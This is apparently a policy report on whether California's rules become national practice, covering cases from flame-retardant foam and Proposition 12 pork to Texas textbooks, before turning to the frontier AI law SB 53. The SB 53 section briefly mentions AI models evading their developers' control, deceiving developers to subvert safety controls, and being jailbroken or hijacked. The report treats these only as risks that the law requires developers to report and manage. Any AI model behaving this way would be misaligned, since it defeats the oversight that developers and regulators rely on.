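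The difference probably depends more on how companies earn their money than on California's size. Microsoft sells mostly software and computing services, so it loses little when a customer refuses the sale of personal data. It had also extended the main rights in Europe's GDPR to customers worldwide in 2018 and already had many of the tools it needed. A company that earns its money by trading data loses much more with each additional state whose residents can refuse the sale.

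Microsoft's announcement shows what the company promised, but gives little evidence of how it later handled requests from people in states such as Ohio. Other states began passing their own privacy laws in 2021, so a company that now offers these rights nationally may be responding to many states' laws, not only California's.

### Pork

Proposition 12, which California voters passed in 2018, bans the sale in California of pork from the offspring of sows kept in less than 24 square feet each, wherever the farm is. The Supreme Court let the law stand in 2023, and California phased it in from that July and enforced it fully from 1 January 2024. *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) tracks prices and sales until January 2026. Before the law took effect, Californians bought 8.5 per cent of the pork sold in American shops.

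Producers could convert all their barns, or convert some and keep the compliant meat separate. Most pork production did not change. In the two years after full enforcement, pork labelled as compliant averaged 5.3 per cent of reported wholesale volume and never rose above about 7.2 per cent. Some compliant meat is sold without a label in other states, because Californians do not buy ham and ribs in the proportions a hog yields. Lwin and colleagues estimate that producers slaughtered at least 11.95 million compliant hogs over the period, still a small part of American production.

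Retail prices followed the same pattern. The gap between California's prices and those in the rest of the country widened by 72.7 cents a pound. This comparison leaves out Massachusetts, which has a similar law. The averages marked on the paper's chart differ by only 62 cents, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the increase is large on either figure.

A lasting price gap like this is evidence of a divided market. If producers everywhere had converted to California's standard, any pork in Ohio could legally be sold in Los Angeles. If Californian shops then paid 70 cents a pound more, wholesalers would send more meat there until the difference shrank to roughly the cost of transport, and shoppers in both states would share the cost of the new barns. The gap can last only because California's law keeps out cheaper pork, which is most of the pork other states eat.

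Cost increases unrelated to the law, such as rising shop rents, are unlikely to explain why pork became more expensive in California. Sausage, which the law exempts, cost 8.6 per cent more there than elsewhere both before and after enforcement, while loins went from 2.0 per cent cheaper than elsewhere to 29.8 per cent more expensive. US Department of Agriculture economists published the first estimates of the law's effect in the Giannini Foundation's *The Implementation of California's Proposition 12* (2024), using data up to 4 February 2024. They found average price increases of 20 per cent for covered products and 41 per cent for loins, as Pork Business' *No Surprise* reported. It was reasonable then to expect the gap to narrow, since farmers needed time to rebuild barns, and UC Agriculture and Natural Resources suggested that premiums might settle lower as supply caught up. Two years later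 the gap remained wide, and California's share of national pork purchases had fallen to 7.1 per cent.

The size of the gap is a less reliable measure of compliance costs. The wholesale premium for compliant pork grew by only 24.2 cents a pound, a third of the retail increase. Of the extra $403.1 million that shoppers in California and Massachusetts paid, Lwin and colleagues attribute 30.2 per cent to payments to farmers, 15.7 per cent to meatpackers' margins and 54.1 per cent to the stage between the packing plant and the shop shelf. They do not separate the cost of handling two kinds of pork from retailers' profit.

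These figures allow a rough comparison between converting all pork and keeping two kinds separate. Reported sales of conventional pork were about 12.3 billion pounds over the 25 months, so making it all compliant at 24.2 cents a pound would have added about $3.0 billion. Shoppers in the two states paid about $282 million beyond the farmers' share. Even if all of that had gone toward keeping the two kinds apart, separation would have cost less than a tenth as much as conversion. The 24.2 cents is a wholesale premium, which is a price rather than a cost and might change if the whole industry converted, but it would have to overstate the cost of conversion more than tenfold to reverse the result.

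### Texas textbooks

The Texas State Board of Education reviews textbooks and publishes a list of those it approves for the state's schools. In 2010, Texas was the second-largest textbook market after California and one of about 20 states that approved books centrally, according to Education Week (2010). Publishers competing for nearly $250 million of purchases in 2002 made hundreds of changes to history and social studies books to get onto the list, according to Education Week (2002).

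For a long time, producing a separate textbook edition for one state was expensive. Before 1994 many schools bought largely uniform national editions, according to The Bend Bulletin's *‘Adoption’ states* (2010), so a change that Texas obtained could end up in classrooms elsewhere. Other states could influence Texas's books too. In 1995 Joe Bill Watkins, the publishers' lobbyist in Texas, urged the state to make its districts buy books for each subject at the same time. Otherwise, he warned in a booklet that Education Week (1995) quoted, publishers might write a history book for another state's criteria and find that redoing it for Texas did "not make economic sense". Watkins was arguing for his clients' interests, but his warning implies that Texas's influence came partly from buying in bulk and on a schedule, as well as from having many pupils.

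A 1994 federal law pushed states to adopt their own curriculum standards, which forced publishers to adapt books to each state's standards, and advances in printing made separate editions cheaper. The Texas Tribune (2010) described the state's national influence as largely a thing of the past. The EDU Ledger reported that publishers could easily substitute passages and would not risk putting one state's controversial curriculum into a book meant for every state.

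Much of this account comes from Jay Diskey, who ran the schools division of the Association of American Publishers. His members had reason to play down Texas's influence in 2010. Texas's state board had just approved contentious history standards, and California lawmakers wanted officials to search textbooks for Texan material. That year, Gilbert Sewall of the American Textbook Council, a research group, told Education Week that publishers still wanted to reuse as much of the Texas edition as they could. APM Research Lab also reports that some experts think a few populous states have an outsized influence on what children learn.

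Both accounts may be right. A publisher can reuse most of a book and replace only the disputed pages, so Texas may still influence the common text while losing influence over those pages. Other states also became a larger market. WRVO (2014) reported that some observers thought Texas's influence was fading because so many states had adopted the Common Core, a shared set of school standards that Texas rejected.

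### Which conditions predicted the outcomes

| Rule | State's market share | Cost of two versions | Practice in other states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame test for furniture foam | About 10% of population in 1975 | Separate product streams | Many firms treated all furniture | Good for some spread; dust measurements suggest it was incomplete |
| Proposition 65 warning labels | About 12% of population | Low, unless a firm cannot track its goods | No duty to warn; some labels travel with the goods | Legal text and firms' accounts |
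| Proposition 65 reformulation | About 12% of population | A second recipe and separate stock | Often the same new product | Interviews, with biomonitoring consistent but unable to isolate the cause |
| Posted privacy policies | About 12% of population | More than one version | One policy for everyone | Practice is plain; the law's part in it is uncertain |
| Consumer privacy rights | About 12% of population | Fairly low | Microsoft promised them nationally; many firms did not | Announcements and policies |
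| Pork from less confined sows | 8.5% of retail purchases | Far below the cost of full conversion | Mostly unchanged | Strong: two years of prices and volumes |
| Texas textbook approval | Second-largest state market | High at first, then much lower | National editions, later state versions | Mostly statements by publishers and critics |

Market size explains very little of the variation in which state rules became national practice. California was large enough in every case to keep most firms selling there, yet only some of its rules spread beyond the state. Texas's share of the American population grew between 1990 and 2010, while its influence over textbooks seems to have declined.

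Comparing the cost of a separate version with the cost of extending compliance explained the outcomes much better. Textbooks are the most useful case because the state kept the same kind of rule while separate editions became cheaper, and publishers replaced the national edition with state versions. Pork is the only case with enough figures to attempt the calculation, and the result matches what producers did. For furniture and reformulated products, the argument is closer to circular, because none of these studies measured the cost of running two product lines and the main evidence that it was high is that firms avoided it.

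The preferences of customers outside the state also mattered, more than Bradford's conditions suggest. She assumes that one product can satisfy both strict and lax rules, which is true of foam and chemicals but not of history books. A passage written to please the Texas board could make a book harder to sell in California, and neither state's version is simply stricter.

The pork case fits Vogel's doubt about rules on how goods are made, since Proposition 12 regulates how pigs are housed. But California could exclude meat from any farm that broke the rule, a power Vogel thought such rules usually lacked, and most farms still did not convert. The cost comparison explains this without a special principle about production methods. These five cases do not test the roles of regulatory capacity and inelastic targets, because all five rules were backed by a regulator or courts and applied to sales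 within the state.

Disclosure rules complicate the theory because the disclosure and the changes in company conduct can spread independently, which the theory does not address. Privacy policies became national, but publishing one gave a company little reason to treat data differently. A Proposition 65 warning can stay in California, but firms disliked it enough to change their products, and they sold the changed products everywhere.

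## What statistical studies of the California effect found

Most statistical research on the California effect tests whether governments adopt stricter rules when their firms sell to markets with strict rules. Only a few studies, mainly about online privacy, measure whether firms follow a rule where no law requires it.

Fredriksson and Millimet ran the most direct test of California's own influence, asking whether other states follow it in pollution policy generally, as Vogel argued they had on car emissions. They used each state's spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994. Their model assumes yardstick competition, in which voters judge their government by comparing it with others, so spending in one state should respond to spending elsewhere. They found that California had at best a minor influence and that its immediate neighbours did not appear to use it as a guide.

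This result doesn't contradict the car history, since California could lead on cars without leading on pollution control as a whole. Spending is also an indirect measure of strictness, because it needn't rise when a state tightens a limit to a level its factories already meet. But spending would presumably rise whether a factory was obeying a new state law or following a company-wide policy modelled on California's. The result is therefore weak evidence against de facto adoption as well as copying.

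### Car exporters and their customers

Studies of cars across countries found much more. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, asked whether developing countries have stricter exhaust standards if they export more cars and parts to strict markets. They also tested for "investing up", the idea that foreign carmakers with local factories push the host country towards stricter rules. Their data covered up to 147 countries, each graded from 0 (no standard, or a weak one) to 4 (the equivalent of the European Union's Euro 4 limits). For each country i they calculated

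export pressure on i = sum over all customers k of (exports from i to k × strictness of k's standard).

They then compared countries' standards in 2008 with their average export pressure and foreign investment over the previous five years, allowing for income and the number of cars on the road. A rise of one standard deviation in export pressure raised the odds of a standard one step stricter by 90.2 per cent, and the same rise in foreign investment raised them by 44.7 per cent. A country with an even chance of the stricter standard would see that chance rise to about 66 per cent in the first case and 59 per cent in the second.

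The export result also held in a tougher test that followed each country from 1993 to 2008 to control for permanent differences between countries, but the investment result did not. Perkins and Neumayer blame poor data, since they had to fill many gaps in the investment figures with zeros. But investment also lost its statistical significance in the 2008 comparison once they allowed for a country's general openness to trade and investment, so the case for investing up is fairly weak.

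Their export measure rises when a country sells to countries with stricter standards, but also when it exports more cars overall. Saikawa avoids this problem by using the share of a country's car exports that goes to places with emission standards. Using data on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000, she estimates the chance that a country without a comprehensive standard adopts its first one in a given year. Adoption occurred in only about 1 per cent of the observations, so she uses a form of logistic regression designed for rare events.

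The coefficient on the export share was 1.79. This means that a country selling all its car exports to regulated markets had about six times the odds of adopting a standard in a given year as a country selling none there, other things equal. The estimate for developing countries alone was similar but less certain. Countries were also more likely to adopt a standard when more of the world already had standards and when they belonged to more environmental organisations, so trade was probably not the only influence.

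Saikawa argues that rival exporters matter too, because a firm with a weak position abroad may fit cleaner technology to stand out. Countries that supplied a small share of their customers' car imports were more likely to adopt standards. But a country that exports hardly any cars also has a small share, so it is hard to attribute the result to pressure from rivals.

Neither regression shows who persuaded the government. Perkins and Neumayer point out that officials might copy an export market's rule to help local industry compete, or because campaigners can show that local factories already make cleaner cars. Saikawa's interviews, including 18 with car industry managers, give more direct evidence for China. They indicated that firms with the technology had lobbied for the European standards China adopted in 2000, against strong opposition from domestic carmakers. This lobbying is close to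 what Vogel described.

### Rules about factories and workers

Vogel expected trade to spread product rules more readily than rules about how firms make things. Holzinger and Sommerer recorded every change in 17 environmental limits, covering both kinds of rule, in 24 countries, most of them European, between 1970 and 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 made the rule stricter. Sixteen of the 53 changes that loosened a rule were purely technical, the result of a new way of testing cars.

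The totals for each type of rule show why so many tightenings are weak evidence of a California effect:

| Type of rule | Limits studied | Tightenings | Share of all changes | Tightenings per limit | Harmonised by the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, such as lead in petrol | 6 | 550 | 97% | 92 | 6 of 6 |
| Production, such as power-station emissions | 8 | 229 | 91% | 29 | 3 of 8 |
| Little bearing on trade, such as motorway noise | 3 | 86 | 90% | 29 | 1 of 3 |

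Governments tightened production rules no more often than rules on motorway noise and recycling, which hardly affect trade. Something other than trade must have been raising standards, perhaps voters' demand for a cleaner environment. Governments tightened product rules about three times as often. Part of that gap comes from counting three car pollutants separately, though the other product limits still average 75 tightenings each. The EU had harmonised all six product rules, so European law may explain more of the gap than exporters do.

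Holzinger and Sommerer tried to separate these influences with a regression on how many times countries tightened their rules. A country's total trade relative to its economy had no significant effect, even on product rules. EU membership did, and its coefficient implies about 39 per cent more tightenings, other things equal. They conclude that governments and firms sought common European rules instead of competing country by country.

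Total trade is a poor test of Vogel's theory, however. Perkins and Neumayer object that it treats a country that sells to strict markets the same as one that sells as much to lax ones. Controlling for EU membership may also hide some trading up, because exporters can lobby in Brussels as well as at home. National rules were often spreading before the EU acted. The number of countries in the sample that limited sulphur in gas oil rose from three in 1970 to eight in 1974, a year before the European directive.

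Labour rights are a harder case for the theory because world trade rules, which let a country turn away a car that pollutes too much, generally don't let it turn away a shirt because the workers who sewed it could not join a union. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, thought importing companies could apply the pressure instead, since they fear campaigns and boycotts over their suppliers. After allegations of abuse in the 1990s, for example, Nike began auditing the factories that supplied it and later published a list of them.

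Greenhill and colleagues studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. They scored each country's laws on the rights to organise, bargain collectively and strike, and separately how far employers and officials respected those rights in practice. They compared each score with the average score of the countries it exported to, weighted by how much each one bought.

When the customers' score for laws was one point higher, the exporter's own score was about 0.29 points higher three years later. That is sizeable, since the standard deviation of countries' scores was only 2.3 points. The corresponding difference for practices was 0.13 points after three years, with no statistically clear effect after one or two. A government can pass a labour law quickly, and foreign buyers can read the law more easily than they can check what happens in a factory.

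Even the result for laws depends on the method. The main model uses differences between countries as well as changes within them. When Greenhill and colleagues looked only at changes within countries, the link to export customers was significant only if they left income and population out of the model. Some lasting difference between countries may explain part of the link. The practice score counts kinds of violation, so it cannot distinguish a country where employers sack ten union members from one where they sack a thousand. A country can also export mainly to places with strict laws and still have weak laws itself. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of Congo sent 68 per cent of its exports to Belgium and its customers averaged 27.4 out of a possible 28.5, but its own score was 10.25.

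The evidence that trade spreads strict rules is therefore strongest for product rules, although nearly all of it comes from cars. Neither the European data nor the American spending data give much sign that trade caused production rules to tighten. One exception is ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how firms manage their environmental impact. Greenhill and colleagues cite research by Prakash and Potoski finding that firms in exporting countries adopt it more when firms in their customers' countries do. But Perkins and Neumayer cite a growing body of research finding that voluntary codes typically do little to reduce pollution. The evidence on labour standards falls in between, with trade having a moderate effect on laws and a weak, slow effect on what employers do.

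### Adoption that leaves no law to count

Almost all of these studies look for new or stricter laws, so they miss a manufacturer that voluntarily starts selling its California product in Nevada. Legislatures may even pass the fewest laws where de facto adoption is most complete, because they have little reason to require what every firm already does.

De facto adoption can also be partial. Perkins and Neumayer describe carmakers that design an engine for the strictest country in a region and use it throughout the region, but fit each country's cars with a catalytic converter that suits the local law, because better converters cost much more. As a result, cars with the same engine meet different emissions standards in different countries. Advanced engines also need cleaner fuel, which refiners usually supply only when governments require it.

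Privacy law has produced the most direct tests, because researchers can read a website's policy and observe some of its behaviour from anywhere. For *The Missing “California Effect” in Data Privacy Law*, the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 696 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, which included the start of the EU's GDPR. He compared the texts by computer and coded a sample by hand. Most American services gave Europeans more protection than Americans, and only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant practices worldwide. Many commentators had expected other firms to follow Google and Facebook, which had announced new policies for users everywhere.

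The thesis that Siegmann and Anderljung cite found wider adoption, but it counted only two of the GDPR's rights. A site can offer those without meeting the law's other requirements, so both findings may be correct. Frankenreiter also doubts that the firms that complied worldwide did so to avoid the cost of separate versions. They may have expected customers to pay for privacy, or wanted to look responsible.

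Companies may not do what their policies say, so Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, tested what they did. The researchers recruited people in Canada and the EU to request their personal data from 35 multinational airlines and social media companies, and compared the replies with the results of studies from 2013. Companies had become better at answering both Canadians and Europeans, although Canada's federal privacy law had not changed. Mahieu and colleagues think the main cause was the EU's willingness to enforce the GDPR.

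That is evidence of influence across a border, but Canadians already had a legal right to see their data. The companies were obeying a Canadian rule better, which is a smaller step than extending a foreign rule to people with no such right. The sample was small, and growing public concern about privacy could also have improved the replies.

Researchers can measure online tracking on a far larger scale. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert et al., 2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that they cut their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR took effect. Sites with audiences outside the EU did the same, although the law did not bind them. The results can depend on when tracking is measured. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) found that tracking at first fell on both American and European news sites,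 but that the fall on European sites reversed within months.

Loading the same sites from different places shows divisibility more clearly. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports on researchers who visited 525 globally popular sites from ten locations. Visitors in the EU encountered 50.5 per cent fewer tracker connections on average than visitors elsewhere. The average site made 4.2 such connections for a visitor in Germany and 11.7 for one in California. Many websites evidently treat visitors differently by location. This is compatible with Peukert and colleagues' result, since a site can reduce tracking for everyone and still track Americans more than Germans.

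### What would detect it in an American state

The same methods would work for a state rule. Researchers could compare versions of a product bought in several states, or what a company promises residents of each state in its policies. Prices are useful evidence when compliance is expensive, as the lasting gap in pork prices showed. For online services, the best data record both where the user is and which audience the site serves. Lukic, Miller and Skiera assembled such data on 718 websites and 2.6 billion page views by European and American consumers.

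As the Proposition 65 study showed, comparing California with other states cannot tell complete spread from no effect. A better design compares two groups of firms, measuring both outside California:

spillover = (change among firms that sell in California) − (change among firms that do not).

If the first group improves more than the second and treats Californians no better than its other customers, the rule has probably spread beyond California. If the first group improves only for Californians, the firms are following the rule only for them. If neither group changes anywhere, the rule has probably had no effect.

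The second group is hard to find because nearly every large national firm sells in California. The firms left for comparison are mostly small or regional and may differ in other ways. If a law applies only to firms above a certain size, and enough firms are close to that size, those just below it might be a better match.

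## What SB 53 requires and whether a developer could comply only in California

SB 53 regulates companies according to the amount of computing used to train their AI models and the revenue they earn. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that threshold.

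Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to train one, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that first passes that threshold in 2026 therefore becomes a large one in January 2027. The statute does not limit the revenue to AI or to California, so a small AI laboratory owned by a big retailer could qualify.

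Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's model must also contribute materially to the harm by doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
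- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A model that helped thousands of people commit small, separate frauds would not meet this definition, however much they stole. The statute also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

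### The duties and who owes them

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must also address the risks from models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

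Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

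Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include deaths or injuries caused by theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The only incident that is reportable without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

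Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. California's public records law does not cover these summaries or the incident reports. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each complainant a monthly update on what the company is doing about the complaint. An engineer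 with no responsibility for safety incidents has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

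Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaches of the reporting and publication duties, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53.

### Companies set their own standards

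SB 53 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, require a licence to train or release a model, or require an outside audit. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties, but the company does not have to hire any.

SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required much more. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists requirements that the legislature left out of SB 53, including yearly independent audits, the ability to shut a model down completely and safety measures before training began. SB 1047 also set the penalty for a first violation at up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the penalty could have been up to $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. An early version of SB 53 included audits for some systems,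 but *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that legislators removed them before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

California made each large developer's own safety standard enforceable instead of writing one itself. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model that can help build biological weapons until outside evaluators have tested the model's safeguards. If the company releases the model without the test, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, even though no law requires such a test. Before SB 53, the company could have broken the same promise at much lower legal risk.

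This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, objects that a company could publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about these risks. That is probably an overstatement, because the statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document without them would not seem to qualify.

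The group's other objection, that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version, is harder to answer. The company must justify the change, but the statute doesn't define an adequate justification. The 30-day publication deadline runs from the change, so a company could apparently start following a weaker framework before the public has seen it. Vague promises are also difficult to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

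### Testing each duty

A company gains from treating states differently only if complying everywhere costs more than maintaining two sets of practices. Whether it does varies among SB 53's duties.

| Duty | Who owes it | Could a company confine it to California? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Large developers | In theory, but it would save nothing |
| Follow the framework | Large developers | Not in training or security; perhaps in some product safeguards |
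| Publish transparency reports | All frontier developers | In theory, but it would save nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The report can stay in California; the monitoring behind it cannot |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Large developers | The summary stays in California; the assessment covers use anywhere |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Largely, by where an employee works |
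| Make no misleading statements | All frontier developers | No, because a public statement reaches everyone |

A company could hide its framework or transparency report from visitors outside California, but it would still have to write the document, and Californians would copy it. These duties have no cost per customer, so a single national version is cheaper than one restricted to California.

What a framework describes is also mostly indivisible. A developer trains a frontier model once and serves it to the whole country. If it promises to test the model for dangerous abilities during training, it could skip the test for other states only by training a separate model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking". Security for model weights cannot differ by state either, because weights stolen from a data centre in Texas are the same ones that Californians use.

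Safeguards added to the finished product are easier to limit to California. A chatbot could refuse dangerous chemistry questions from accounts in California and answer them elsewhere. SB 53 does not expressly forbid this, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths anywhere, and somebody in Nevada could use the model to attack Los Angeles. A framework that guarded only against misuse by users in California would leave most of the risk in place, and the company would have trouble justifying that.

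Incident reporting only partly benefits other states. To comply, a company needs a way to detect serious incidents wherever its model runs, so users in Ohio benefit from that monitoring. But the company reports the incidents to California, and Ohio's government may never see the reports. California may share them with the federal government, but the statute does not expressly mention other states' governments. Only the 24-hour warning about imminent danger might go to an authority in Ohio.

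The whistleblower rules are the easiest to confine to California. Employers already follow different labour laws in different states, and a developer can give its Californian safety staff a right that their colleagues in Seattle lack. Some companies may use one policy for everyone because safety teams often work across offices, but under SB 53 they have less reason to extend the whistleblower rules beyond California than to use the same published documents everywhere.

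### Refusing to serve Californians

A developer can also avoid a state's rules by leaving its market. Several online services have done this by blocking visitors whose internet addresses appeared to be in the state. Pornhub blocked Utah in 2023 and Texas in 2024 instead of checking visitors' ages as those states' laws required. In August 2025 Bluesky, a social network with a small staff, blocked Mississippi over a law that would have made it verify every user's age.

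Other companies have withheld single features from particular states. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, but left out Illinois and Texas. Both states restrict the collection of biometric data, such as the geometry of a face. Four years later Meta switched off some camera filters in the same two states and said it wanted to avoid lawsuits.

Mississippi's law would have required a check on every user, and the biometric laws created a legal risk for every face a company scanned. Companies avoided those burdens by withdrawing, and they gave up only a small state or a minor feature. SB 53 adds almost no burden per user, so a developer would save little by blocking Californians.

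A developer that left California would lose much more than it would pay in fines. California has about 12 per cent of the country's population and, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the world's fourth-largest economy. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, with all its sales in the United States and spread evenly by population, would earn about $60 million of that in California. It would have to pay the maximum penalty of $1 million 60 times a year before fines equalled the revenue it gave up by leaving. Many of its business customers in other states would also leave, because an app built on a model that excludes Californians cannot serve Californians either.

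### The connection to California

Blocking Californians might not exempt a company from SB 53, because the law doesn't explicitly limit its coverage to developers with customers, staff or offices in the state. It applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model. A transparency report is due when the developer makes the model available to a third party, and the text does not specify that the third party must be in California.

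California's legislators have written narrower rules. An older state law on disclosing training data applies when a developer makes a system "publicly available to Californians", according to CalMatters' copy of the SB 53 digest. A proposed ballot measure, *AI Worker Protection*, would have excluded activity wholly outside California with no material connection to the state's users, facilities or personnel. It would have regulated only companies that do their main frontier AI research in California or have at least 100 people there working on frontier AI.

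Some commentators have read a similar limit into SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the transparency report as a duty that arises when a company releases a model in California, and The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) says the law may affect companies based elsewhere less. The statute does not distinguish by where a model is released or where a company is based. A court might still require some connection to California, because the Constitution limits how far one state can regulate conduct in others.

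OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, so their connection to the state is obvious. If one of them moved its headquarters to Texas, SB 53 as written would still apply to it, and it would still be selling to Californians. A company that also moved its laboratories and blocked Californian users would have a better case that the law could not be applied to it, but it would have to rely on the Constitution.

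Moving would also take time. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies can't move all their researchers out of the state within months. That seems right, but it matters less for SB 53, because complying costs so little that few companies would move to avoid it.

California has its own reason not to drive AI developers away. An August 2026 report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Dependence on a few companies could make legislators more cautious about strict rules, the same pressure that drives the Delaware effect.

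### Who the law covers and who it misses

SB 53 does not list the companies it covers or require developers to register. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) instead says that the 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies located in California will have to follow the requirements. However, most AI companies don't train models nearly large enough for the law to cover.

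Brookings also says that no current model meets the computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of covered companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that, by outside analysts' estimates, a few models had already passed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories soon would. Their account is more convincing. They also add xAI to the list of likely large developers, because it bought the social network X in 2025 and affiliates' revenue counts.

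Microsoft is the most useful company on the list for testing California's influence because its headquarters are in Washington State. It also has offices in California, so it is not a perfect test.

Developers can fall outside the law by using less computing power. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were below the law's computing threshold in 2025. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking and to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Better training methods could also produce more dangerous models with less computing power. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds, but only the legislature can change them.

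A foreign developer above the threshold has the same duties as an American one. The Attorney General could sue a foreign company, but might struggle to collect a penalty from one with no staff, offices or money in the United States.

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the weights. An open-weight model is harder to limit by state than a hosted chatbot, because someone who downloads it in Nevada can send it to California. A developer can still use a licence to forbid use in a particular place. In 2024 Meta withheld rights to some of its Llama models from people and companies based in the European Union, although it could not stop copies from circulating there.

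People who modify an open-weight model mostly fall outside SB 53. The law covers a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a company that makes small changes to another developer's model would not seem to count. If that company removed the model's original safeguards, the law's reporting duties and penalties would not apply to it.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything. It would have to publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it would not need a framework. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law. Brookings mentions a concern that companies might arrange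 their operations to keep revenue under $500 million, though the affiliate rule makes this difficult to do by splitting a company in two.

### A national standard with modest content

Brookings argues that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard" because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. It compares the law to the California Consumer Privacy Act, as does Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, which applies the term "California effect" to SB 53. The comparison is poor because many companies gave the privacy law's rights only to Californians. But the conclusion is still plausible for SB 53, because a company saves nothing by publishing its framework in only one state or by training a separate model for that state.

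The requirements that spread beyond California may be weak, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no routine way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on whistleblowers, journalists and the Attorney General's suspicions. If a company finds a catastrophic risk in a model that people are already using, the law does not require it to reduce the risk unless its own framework does. The statute mentions due care only in its findings and attaches no penalty to a lack of it, although Brookings describes the law as creating a "duty of care".

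Much of what SB 53 requires was also not new. The Legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Lawfare describes the law as formalising what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did. For those companies, SB 53 mainly adds a list of subjects to cover and a penalty for not following their own frameworks. It requires more of any large developer that had published little.

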